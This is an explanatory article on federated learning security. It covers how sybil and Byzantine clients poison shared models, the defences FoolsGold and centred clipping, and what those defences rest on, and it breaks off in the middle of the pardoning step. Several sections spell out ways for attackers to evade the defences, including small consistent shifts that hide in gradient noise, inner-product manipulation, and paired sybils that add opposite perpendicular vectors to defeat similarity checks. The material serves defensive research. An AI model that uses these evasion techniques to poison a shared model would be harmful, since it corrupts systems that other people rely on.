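# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning from their update history: FoolsGold and centred clipping

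## Federated learning and the clients that attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central *server*, which merges the changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic algorithm, designed with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used the method for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). Hospitals have used it to train models on their medical records, and banks to train fraud detectors.

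The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check directly whether a client trained honestly. A client can send a harmful update, and one attacker can run many clients at once. But training takes many rounds, so a server that keeps clients' earlier updates can compare them over time. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction, since clients under one attacker's control tend to push the model the same way. Centred clipping uses the previous round's combined result as a reference point and limits how far any client can pull the new result away from it, without comparing clients with each other.

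*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) distinguishes between robust ways of combining updates and methods that detect and filter out malicious clients. Centred clipping limits harm without identifying malicious clients. FoolsGold does a little of both, because a client whose weight falls to zero is effectively excluded from training. Other defences keep a score for each client and remove those that score badly.

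### One training round

Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$. This is a long vector, with 1,663,370 entries in one of the small image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of the model $w$ on them, the loss being the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With $n$ examples in total, the aim is to minimise

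$$f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

A round goes as follows.

1. The server picks the clients for the round. If the clients are phones, it usually takes only devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server broadcasts $w_t$ to them.
3. Each client trains locally. It starts from $w = w_t$ and repeats $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla F_k(w)$, usually on a small batch of its examples at a time, until it has its own parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step.
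4. Each client sends its *update*, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$.
5. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the model, $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$, where $n$ now counts only the examples of the clients that took part.

The *aggregation rule* is the function that combines all the updates of a round into one. Here it is a weighted average, and the server has to trust the $n_k$ that each client reports. Many experiments on attacks give every client the same weight.

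McMahan and colleagues describe two versions of step 3. In *FedSGD*, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, each client computes a single gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ and sends that, and the server takes the step itself:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k .$$

In *FedAvg*, or federated averaging, each client takes several steps before it reports, to save communication. A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes through them in batches of $B$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps, so a client with 600 images that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a small network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but only 20 rounds of FedAvg with these settings.

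The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg affects any comparison of updates. A FedSGD update reflects one gradient at the shared model, while a FedAvg update is the sum of many steps on one client's data. More local steps make the clients' models diverge further before the server averages them (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*).

### How honest clients differ

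McMahan and colleagues measured the figure of 20 rounds after shuffling the 60,000 MNIST images and dealing 600 to each of 100 clients. Every client's data then come from the same distribution. This is the *IID* case (independent and identically distributed), in which $F_k$ equals $f$ on average over the random split. They also tried a harsh *non-IID* split, in which they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. On this split, FedAvg needed 229 rounds and FedSGD needed 483.

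Real clients' data is nearly always non-IID, and Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. Labels vary with place, since photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. The same label can look different, because people write the same character with a different slant or stroke width. People can also label the same input differently, as when two readers disagree about whether a sentence is friendly. Honest clients therefore send different updates. A client that holds only 3s and 8s will change the model differently from one that holds only 1s and 4s, so an unusual update is weak evidence of malice.

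Honest updates also differ when the data are IID, because each client computes its gradient on a random batch. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, describe this *gradient noise* in the usual way. A client's gradient $g_k(w)$ equals the true gradient on average, and its variance around the true gradient has a bound $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k(w)-\nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 .$$

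Larger batches reduce the noise in client updates, with the typical deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In a *time-coupled attack*, attackers hide a small push in this noise and repeat that push in the same direction every round.

### Byzantine clients and sybils

A *Byzantine client* is one that may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that can fail in any way. It does not imply bad intent. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) list software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes, alongside deliberate attack. The fraction of clients that are Byzantine is $\delta$. A defence against Byzantine clients has to withstand the worst message such a client could send, a strong requirement that much of the theory relies on.

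*Sybils* are multiple client identities controlled by one attacker. An attacker can easily flood an open system with sybils if clients can join and leave freely. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) proposed FoolsGold as a defence in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*. CAPTCHAs or cryptographic keys tied to a device could make sybil attacks harder, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the operator register all participants in advance. Fung and colleagues assume that such checks are absent or that the attacker can bypass them.

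In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker tries to make the model err on chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise. In one of Fung and colleagues' experiments, every sybil trains on the same images of the digit 1, all labelled 7, so that the final model will read 1s as 7s. The *attack rate* is the share of targeted test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. A model that misreads every 1 can still get almost nine in ten MNIST digits right, so its overall accuracy can look only slightly low. Backdoors are even harder to notice. In another of their experiments, the sybils add a white pixel to the bottom-right corner of their images and label them all 7, to teach the model to classify any image with that pixel as a 7.

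*Untargeted poisoning* aims to lower accuracy overall. In its crudest form, sign flipping, a client computes an honest gradient and sends its negative, perhaps enlarged. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it more useful to sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the training data and then follows the protocol, or tampers with the training or the update itself. Most of their data-poisoning attacks are targeted and most of their update-tampering attacks are untargeted, but there are exceptions. Avent and colleagues add that targeted and untargeted attacks overlap, since an attack on a feature that every input shares would damage the whole model.

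### Who can see what

The server receives the updates and keeps the shared model. It has no access to the training data, and Fung and colleagues assume it is honest. Attackers have their own data and, because of the broadcast in step 2, receive the shared model in every round in which one of their clients takes part. They can subtract one round's model from the next to get the combined update of all clients, but they can't see what any single honest client sent. Extra sybils give an attacker more influence but no more information, since all of them receive the same model.

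Theorists usually assume a stronger attacker than this. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients can see everything the honest clients compute, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that they can plan together and see every vector the other clients send. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against a real one who knows less. Experiments give no such guarantee, because a defence that stops a poorly informed or unimaginative attacker may fail against a better one.

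How often an attacker can act depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-silo* training, among perhaps 2 to 100 organisations that take part in most rounds, from *cross-device* training, on up to ten billion phones or other devices. In cross-device training the server typically draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and each will probably take part only once in training a given model. A single malicious client therefore matters little there, but it could matter a great deal among ten hospitals. A defender also cannot compare a client's update with its earlier ones if the client takes part only once.

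### Why a plain average fails

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine client can make the average of the clients' updates equal any vector it chooses. The same is true of any other fixed weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a model of only two parameters and five clients of equal weight. Four honest clients send $(1.0, 0.2)$, $(0.8, 0.0)$, $(1.2, 0.1)$ and $(1.0, 0.1)$. These add up to $(4.0, 0.4)$, so their average is $(1.0, 0.1)$. The fifth client wants the result to be $(-1, 0)$, which would move the model backwards. It multiplies its goal by five and subtracts the honest sum:

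$$5\cdot(-1,0)-(4.0,0.4)=(-9.0,-0.4).$$

The five updates now average exactly $(-1, 0)$. The fifth client needed to know the sum of the honest updates to reach this target exactly, but a guess works nearly as well. If it infers from the last two shared models that honest clients are sending about $(1, 0)$ each, it can send $(-9, 0)$, and the average is $(-1, 0.08)$.

The malicious update is about nine times as long as the honest ones, which suggests replacing the average with a rule that ignores extreme values. Three such rules are standard, and all use only the current round's updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the first two in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

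- The *coordinate-wise median* takes, for each parameter separately, the middle one of the clients' values.
- The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours.

To use Krum, the server assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f=1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. Krum selects $(1.0, 0.1)$, which has a score of 0.05, while the malicious update scores over 190. The median is also $(1.0, 0.1)$, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives about $(0.93, 0.07)$.

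Krum throws away all updates but one. *Multi-Krum* averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead, and practitioners tend to prefer it, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note. They also gave the first proof that it is robust. Their measure of robustness takes the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and divides it by the average squared distance of the honest updates from that same average. A rule's coefficient is the worst value that this ratio can reach, and no rule can have a coefficient below

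$$\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With 100 clients, this floor is 0.125 if 10 are Byzantine and 2 if 40 are. If 50 are, no rule can offer any guarantee, because the updates don't reveal which half is honest. The permitted error also grows with the spread of the honest updates, so when clients' data are non-IID, a rule can meet its guarantee and still give a result far from the honest average.

An attacker who can create identities at will can exceed any limit on the number of malicious clients. Against ten honest clients, ten of these identities, called sybils, are enough to remove every guarantee of this kind, and more than ten form a majority. Fung and colleagues make this their main objection to the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which all need such a limit.

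FoolsGold therefore does without such a limit and compares the directions of clients' contributions. Its measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Two sybils that send $(-9, -0.4)$ and $(-4.5, -0.2)$ are far apart by Krum's distance measure, but their cosine similarity is 1. The honest updates $(1.0, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, 0.0)$ also have a similarity of 0.98, as updates from clients with similar data would, so high similarity in a single round is not enough to distinguish attackers from honest clients whose updates agree.

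## What one round of updates cannot show

In the five-client example, the malicious update was about nine times as long as the honest ones, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all limited its effect. An attacker who expects such a rule can instead use a time-coupled attack, in which each round's shift is small enough to pass for gradient noise. Over many rounds the noise largely cancels, while shifts that always point the same way add up, so a server keeps a history to tell them apart.

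### A small shift over 100 rounds

In an example with one parameter, honest clients report its gradient with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a malicious client adds $0.3\sigma$ to every report it makes. If the noise is normally distributed, 38% of honest reports in any one round lie at least $0.3\sigma$ above the honest mean, so the server cannot identify the malicious client from that round alone.

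Now suppose the server averages each client's reports over $T$ rounds, measuring each report from that round's mean because the gradient changes as the model improves. The noise in an honest client's average shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, the *standard error*, which is $0.1\sigma$ after 100 rounds. The malicious client's average is still $0.3\sigma$ above the honest mean, which is now three standard errors. An honest client's average would be that far above the mean by chance about once in 740 times. An attacker who adds only $0.1\sigma$ would reach three standard errors only after 900 rounds.

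The attack damages the model in the meantime. If 5 of 25 clients each add $0.3\sigma$, the average of all 25 moves by $0.06\sigma$ per round, which is well within the average's noise of $0.2\sigma$. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to $6\sigma$, while the noise adds up to only about $2\sigma$.

All of this assumes IID data. An honest client with unusual data also differs consistently from the others, and 100 rounds of history make that difference as easy to see as a malicious client's.

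### "A little is enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned the idea into an attack. Earlier work, they point out, had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do harm. Their malicious clients instead estimate, for each parameter $j$, the mean $\bar g_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest clients' values, and then all send

$$\bar g_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

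The malicious clients don't need to see any honest update to do this. With IID data, they can estimate both quantities from what they compute on their own data.

The multiplier $z$ should be as large as possible without exposing the attack. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, the attacker needs two honest clients to form a majority. If two honest values lie further out than the malicious value, the malicious value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues set $z$ to the point below which 48 out of 50 values of a standard normal distribution fall, which is 1.75. Karimireddy and colleagues more carefully count only the honest clients, so 24 of the 26 values should fall below the point, and $z$ is about 1.43.

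Krum fails for a different reason. Write $V$ for the sum of all the $\sigma_j^2$. The average squared distance between two honest updates is $2V$, since both are noisy. The average squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is $(1+z^2)V$, because the malicious update carries the shift but no noise. When $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer on average to the honest updates than they are to each other. It also has identical copies at distance zero, so its Krum score is very low and Krum tends to select it.

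### Turning the aggregate against the gradient

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduces the other attack, *inner-product manipulation*. The guarantees for the median and Krum limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient $g$. But training needs the aggregate to point roughly the same way as $g$, so that their inner product is not negative. Early in training, when $g$ is long, a small distance ensures this. Near the end, $g$ shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so an aggregate can satisfy the distance guarantee and still have a negative inner product with $g$.

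Malicious clients can send $-\varepsilon$ times the average honest update. A large $\varepsilon$ works against the median. In a one-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, three honest clients send $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$, with a mean of $0.1$, and two malicious clients send $-4$ and $-2$. The median is $-0.1$, which has the wrong sign. When honest clients outnumber malicious ones by one, the attacker can reverse the median's expected direction if the gradient in every parameter is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$, where $h$ is the number of honest clients. With 13 honest and 12 malicious clients, that threshold is about $0.29\sigma$.

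The attacker needs a small $\varepsilon$ to fool Krum. Six honest clients send values from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three malicious clients send $-0.1$. Each malicious value has two identical neighbours and lies close to the lowest honest values, so Krum picks $-0.1$. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against an attacker who sent the opposite of the gradient, but they enlarged the malicious update, and its size made it easy for Krum to reject.

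*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks in the same form. Every malicious client sends $\bar g + \zeta a$, the honest average plus a multiple of some direction $a$. For "a little is enough", $a$ follows the standard deviations. For inner-product manipulation, $a = -\bar g$, so a $\zeta$ of 1.1 means the malicious clients send $-0.1\,\bar g$. If 11 of 25 clients are malicious, a plain average gives $(14-1.1)/25$, or about half, of $\bar g$, so training slows down but continues in the right direction. Krum, however, may return the reversed update $-0.1\,\bar g$ itself.

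### Memoryless rules under attack

A *memoryless* rule uses only the current round's updates. Baruch and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images among 51 clients and trained a seven-layer network, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. To find how large a shift matters, they first made every client shift every parameter, with no defence in place. A shift of half a standard deviation cut the best accuracy to 28.4%, and a full standard deviation cut it to 20.9%. MNIST was less sensitive, with a full standard deviation cutting accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4%.

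In the next experiment, 20% of the clients were malicious, with $z = 1$. One of the rules tested, *Bulyan*, uses Krum repeatedly to shortlist updates and then takes a trimmed mean of the shortlist.

| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy that remains, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The falls must be relative to the starting accuracy, since accuracy cannot fall 66 points from 59.6%, and the last column is calculated on that basis. The plain average did best because it diluted the attack. If one client in five shifts its update by $\sigma$, the average moves by only $0.2\sigma$, whereas Krum adopts a single update whole. Bulyan's shortlist can make the attack worse, because malicious clients that are 24% of the total can form up to 48% of the shortlist. The plain average is still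 unsafe, since one client can set it to any value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure which rule the server uses could assign one client to that crude attack and the rest to the subtle one.

Malicious clients can also plant a backdoor within the same small range. In another test, 12 of the 51 clients trained a model to classify any image with a bright patch in its corner as class 0, then kept every parameter within $0.2\sigma_j$ of the mean. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under the plain average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 points under the three robust rules.

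Karimireddy and colleagues repeated the "a little is enough" attack on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-20, and 25 clients. Every robust rule they tried ended with accuracy well below that of a plain average with no attackers. They report these results only as curves, and their paper gives the number of malicious clients as 5 in the main text but 11 in an appendix.

These tests do not show that the damage comes from accumulation, because a shift could also do its harm within each round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested this by running "a little is enough" against the trimmed mean, both in its normal form and with the sign of the shift reversed every round. The reversal kept each round's shift the same size but made successive shifts cancel. The normal attack did its usual damage, while with alternating signs the model converged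 normally. The comparison is well chosen because only the consistency of the shift changed, but they report it as a plot, without accuracy figures, and for only one aggregation rule.

On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the cosine similarity between the attackers' shifts in consecutive rounds averaged 0.94 over 6,250 rounds. It rose to 0.995 and 0.999 when clients sent running averages of their gradients with $\beta = 0.9$ and $0.99$. The attackers do not have to coordinate over time to be this consistent, because standard deviations are never negative and change slowly during training, so a shift that follows them keeps nearly the same direction. An attacker who wants to do damage with small shifts has to be consistent, and a record of past updates can reveal that consistency.

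### Why a better memoryless rule would not help

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every *permutation-invariant* algorithm has this weakness, including the median and Krum. Suppose a table holds all the gradients that the server receives, with one row per round and one column per client. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the entries within each row are shuffled, using a different shuffle for each row.

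Every memoryless rule of this kind does not use information about which client sent which update. A client's number is informative only if the server links that client's updates across rounds, which a memoryless rule never does. Some rules with memory are also permutation-invariant. Centred clipping on raw gradients stores the last aggregate, but shuffling the clients leaves that aggregate unchanged, so the result applies to it too. It lost accuracy along with the other rules in the ResNet-20 experiment.

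The theorem concerns losses that are *strongly convex*, which means that they curve upwards at least as steeply as the parabola $\mu x^2/2$. Such a loss has a single minimum $x^\star$ and is the easiest kind to minimise. For any permutation-invariant algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which its output $\tilde x_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde x_t)]-f(x^\star)\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right),$$

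where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor and $\delta$ is again the Byzantine fraction. More rounds do not reduce this error, and it grows without limit as the loss gets flatter.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, estimate that Byzantine clients can hide a bias of about $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ in one round. If the loss is $\mu x^2/2$, the gradient at $x$ is $\mu x$, so the model comes to rest where $\mu x = \sigma\sqrt{\delta}$. The loss there is $\delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$.

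The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server. Here they are with $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 1$, $\delta = 0.24$ and 200 clients, so up to 48 can be Byzantine.

- In the *noisy* problem, every client is honest. At the point $x$, a client's gradient is usually $x$, but with probability 0.04 it is $x - 5$. The average gradient is $x - 0.2$, so the minimum is at 0.2.
- In the *attacked* problem, the loss is $x^2/2$, with its minimum at 0. Honest clients always send exactly $x$. Each round the Byzantine clients draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of rare gradients in the noisy problem, and that many of them send $x - 5$.

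In both problems, the server receives about 192 copies of $x$ and 8 copies of $x-5$ in a typical round. An algorithm that does not use the senders' identities must treat both problems the same way. Its output cannot be within 0.1 of both minima, so it fails on at least one of the problems, however long it runs.

A server that keeps a record for each client could easily tell the two problems apart. In the noisy problem, each client sends the rare value about once in 25 rounds, so after 100 rounds only three or four of the 200 clients would never have sent it. In the attacked problem, at least 152 would never have sent it.

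The theorem applies only if there are enough Byzantine clients to imitate the noise in every round. The condition is $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine fraction of the $n$ clients and $t$ is the number of rounds. This means at least 32 Byzantine clients for 1,000 rounds, and 39 for the 6,250 rounds in the experiments by Özfatura and colleagues. Tests with 25 clients fall outside the theorem, so they are separate evidence that memoryless rules fail. The theorem also describes a worst case, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular problem. Still, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites the two attacks and this proof as the reason that a robust aggregation rule alone is not enough.

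Larger client batches can remove the need for a history by reducing $\sigma$. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size must grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, so each client computes on the order of $T^2$ gradients. For 1,000 rounds, that is about a million gradients instead of a thousand.

Clients' update histories distinguish the two problems only because the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If the attacker could corrupt a different random set of clients each round, every client in the attacked problem would send the rare value about once in 25 rounds, as in the noisy one, and the two problems would match even client by client. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues drew their malicious clients afresh in each round, which makes records of individual clients nearly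 useless. Training can still succeed if identities change only in some rounds.

### What a server can remember

The simplest record is a *sum* of each client's updates. A steady shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the sum increasingly reflects the direction in which a client consistently pushes the model. FoolsGold uses these sums to find clients that are too similar. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed SafeguardSGD in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. It adds up each client's gradients over a window of rounds, finds a client whose sum is close to those of more than half of the clients, and drops any client whose sum is too far from that one. FoolsGold flags a group of sybils with similar sums, but SafeguardSGD treats the group as part of the consensus if it is large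 enough. Storing the sums takes a lot of memory. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, 1,000 clients would need about 6.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

A *running average* gives recent rounds more weight. With $\beta = 0.99$, it covers roughly the last 100 rounds. Averaging reduces the noise in honest updates, so a steady shift stands out. Clients can compute the average themselves and send it instead of the raw gradient, so the server need not store anything per client. Because old rounds fade from the average, a client that malfunctioned once recovers its standing, and so does an attacker that stops for long enough.

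The *last aggregate* combines all clients' updates into one vector. The server can use it to estimate roughly where the next honest update should lie, and so to spot updates that jump unusually far. But it does not show which clients caused a slow drift, and if the drift has already affected the aggregate, the server measures the next round from the wrong starting point.

A server can also calculate a *predicted update* for each client from the client's last update and the change in the shared model since then. A client that trains on the same data every round should send updates reasonably close to the predicted ones, so a large error suggests that the client is making up its updates or has changed its behaviour. This check would miss a client that trains faithfully on mislabelled images, because its updates would be just as predictable as an honest client's.

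A *score* condenses a client's record into one number, which takes almost no memory to store. How much it can reveal depends on what the server adds to it each round. Suppose again that a malicious client adds $0.3\sigma$ to each report, and that the noise is normal. If the server counts the rounds in which a client's report lies above the honest median, an honest client reaches about 50 in 100 rounds, give or take 5, and the malicious client reaches about 62. If the server instead adds up squared distances from the mean, in units of $\sigma^2$, an honest client reaches about 100, give or take 14, and the malicious client reaches only 109, which is within the normal range for an honest client. The second score separates them less well because squaring the distance discards the direction of the shift.

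## Computing FoolsGold weights from client histories

FoolsGold gives every client a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 in each round, based on the sum of the client's updates so far, and multiplies the client's new update by that weight. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh described the algorithm in a 2018 preprint, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, and repeated it with few changes in their 2020 paper. They call $\alpha_i$ a learning rate for the client, but it is separate from the learning rate $\eta$ that clients use in their own training.

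### The assumption about sybils

FoolsGold assumes that sybils with a common target send updates that are more alike than the updates of honest clients.

The small classifier that Fung and colleagues trained on MNIST shows why this is plausible. It has a row of 784 weights for each digit, one per pixel, and turns the ten rows' scores into probabilities. If all weights start at zero, every digit has probability 0.1. Training on an image $x$ labelled 7 then adds a multiple of $0.9x$ to the row for 7 and subtracts the same multiple of $0.1x$ from each other row. So if each client holds images of only one digit, the cosine similarity of two clients' first updates is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the clients' digits match and $-1/9$ if they differ. The second is the cosine similarity of their average images, which is positive when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

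Two sybils that both train on 1s labelled 7 have the same label and the same images, so their similarity is close to 1. Two honest clients with different digits have a similarity between $-0.11$ and 0, as do a sybil and the honest client that holds the 1s. An honest client with real 7s is the honest client most similar to the sybils, because it uses the same label. Its similarity to them equals that between an average 7 and an average 1. These exact figures hold only for the first round, since the probabilities stop being equal once training starts.

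Honest clients are easiest to tell apart when their data differ. Fung and colleagues list non-IID data among FoolsGold's assumptions in the slides for their conference talk, but they write in the paper that FoolsGold does not rely on non-IID data, because random batches make honest updates differ even when the data are IID.

Fung and colleagues classify sybil attacks by the data the sybils use, how closely they coordinate and whether they stay in the system. They designed FoolsGold specifically for sybils that train on the same poisoned data and keep their identities throughout. A sybil that leaves and rejoins under a new name starts again with an empty history.

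FoolsGold also requires each class to appear in the data of at least one honest client, or the model could not learn that class even without an attack. Training must run in synchronous rounds. The server must see each client's update separately, which rules out *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

### Summing each client's updates

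In round $T$, the server adds each client's new update to its record:

$$H_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{i,t}.$$

The reason for summing is that even sybils with the same data send different updates in any one round, because each trains on a random batch. Suppose a sybil's update is a fixed poisoning vector of length 1 plus independent noise of length about 3. In a model with thousands of parameters, the noise vectors of two sybils are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity of their updates in one round is about $1/(1+9)=0.1$. After $T$ rounds, the poisoning part of each sum has length $T$ and the noise part only about $3\sqrt{T}$, which gives

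$$\cos(H_1,H_2)\approx\frac{T^2}{T^2+9T}=\frac{1}{1+9/T}.$$

This is 0.92 after 100 rounds and 0.99 after 1,000. Two sybils that look unrelated in one round become nearly identical in their histories.

But the same calculation applies to honest clients. If two of them have IID data, their updates have the same average, so the sums of their updates also become more aligned as the noise cancels. The claim that batch noise keeps honest clients' updates dissimilar is therefore more convincing for a single round than for a long history. Fung and colleagues left the history out of most of their experiments and tested its effect separately.

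FoolsGold sums each client's updates before the server weights them, so a client with a weight of zero still builds up a history. The direction of a long history changes slowly. With a plain sum, a client that has sent poisoned updates for 1,000 rounds would need many honest rounds to look different from the other sybils.

### Choosing which parameters to compare

Before comparing histories, the server decides which parameters count. Sybils could otherwise hide their common purpose behind differences that do no work. Suppose two sybils both want to send the poisoned update $a$. They agree on a vector $\zeta$ that is perpendicular to $a$, and send

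$$v_1=a+\zeta,\qquad v_2=a-\zeta.$$

The two updates still add up to $2a$, so the model receives the full attack. Their similarity, however, is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert\zeta\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert\zeta\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if $\zeta$ is as long as $a$, and negative if it is longer. If the sybils use the same $\zeta$ every round, summing the updates does not help, since $\zeta$ adds up just as $a$ does.

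An attacker does best to put $\zeta$ in parameters that matter neither to the attack nor to the model. Models trained on MNIST have many of these, because a weight attached to a black pixel has no effect on the prediction. The pixels at the edges of MNIST images are nearly always black. Fung and colleagues therefore compare clients only on *indicative features*, the parameters that matter to the model's correct predictions, whether or not the attack has to change them.

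FoolsGold identifies these parameters by size, because a large weight in the output layer, which computes the final class scores, strongly influences the predicted probabilities. The server normalises the sizes across classes so that no class dominates, then uses them in one of two ways.

- *Hard* weighting keeps a fixed share of the largest parameters and ignores the rest. The MNIST classifier has 7,840 weights, so a share of 0.1% leaves only 8 of them.
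- *Soft* weighting keeps all the parameters and gives each an importance in proportion to its size.

Hard weighting needs a well-chosen share of weights to compare. Against a pair of sybils using $\zeta$ on MNIST, the defence worked once the share fell below about 10%, but at 1% the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also look alike when the server compares so few weights. Soft weighting did about as well as the best hard setting and is more practical because it doesn't require choosing a share.

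The two copies of $\zeta$ cancel in the model, so they do not enlarge the weights they affect, and the filter continues to discount those weights. A backdoor is harder for the filter to handle. The white pixel in the corner of the sybils' images lies in the black background, so its weights matter little to ordinary images and may stay small until the attack has begun to succeed. The comparison then has to rely on other similarities between the sybils' updates.

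For deep networks, the server compares only the output layer. Fung and colleagues' reason is that the size of a weight in an earlier layer doesn't translate directly into influence on the output. SqueezeNet, a compact image network with 727,000 parameters, has only about 5,000 in its output layer. Comparing only this layer also requires much less computation, but it leaves most of a client's update unexamined.

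### Comparing directions

The server now computes the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ of every pair of histories $H_i$ and $H_j$, using the parameter weights.

Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity over distance because it does not depend on an update's length, which a sybil can easily change. The length of honest updates also varies for harmless reasons, such as the client's learning rate.

Fung and colleagues add in the preprint that an attacker cannot change an update's direction without weakening the attack. This is true of a sybil acting alone but not of a pair, since $v_1$ and $v_2$ have different directions but together do as much damage as two copies of $a$. In the 2020 paper they say only that the direction indicates the update's objective.

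FoolsGold neither considers nor limits the length of an update, so a client with an unusual direction can have full weight and send a very large update. Fung and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because, they argue, defences based on size already stop them. They recommend running FoolsGold with one of these defences.

For each client, the server then records the highest similarity to any other client:

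$$v_i=\max_{j\neq i}cs_{ij}.$$

A maximum works better here than an average. With two sybils and ten honest clients, a sybil with a similarity of 0.98 to its partner and 0 to everyone else has an average similarity of only 0.09. Its maximum is 0.98 however many honest clients there are, and adding more sybils cannot lower it.

This example has three honest clients, A, B and C, and two sybils, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The numbers below are invented, but C could be the client with real 7s from the MNIST example, whose updates resemble the sybils'.

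| | A | B | C | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $S_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $S_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |

If the server set weights directly from $v_i$, it would punish C heavily for its resemblance to the sybils.

### Pardoning honest clients that resemble sybils

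C resembles the sybils, but the sybils resemble each other even more. FoolsGold uses this gap in a step that Fung and colleagues call *pardoning*. Whenever client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, the server reduces $i$'s similarity to $j$:

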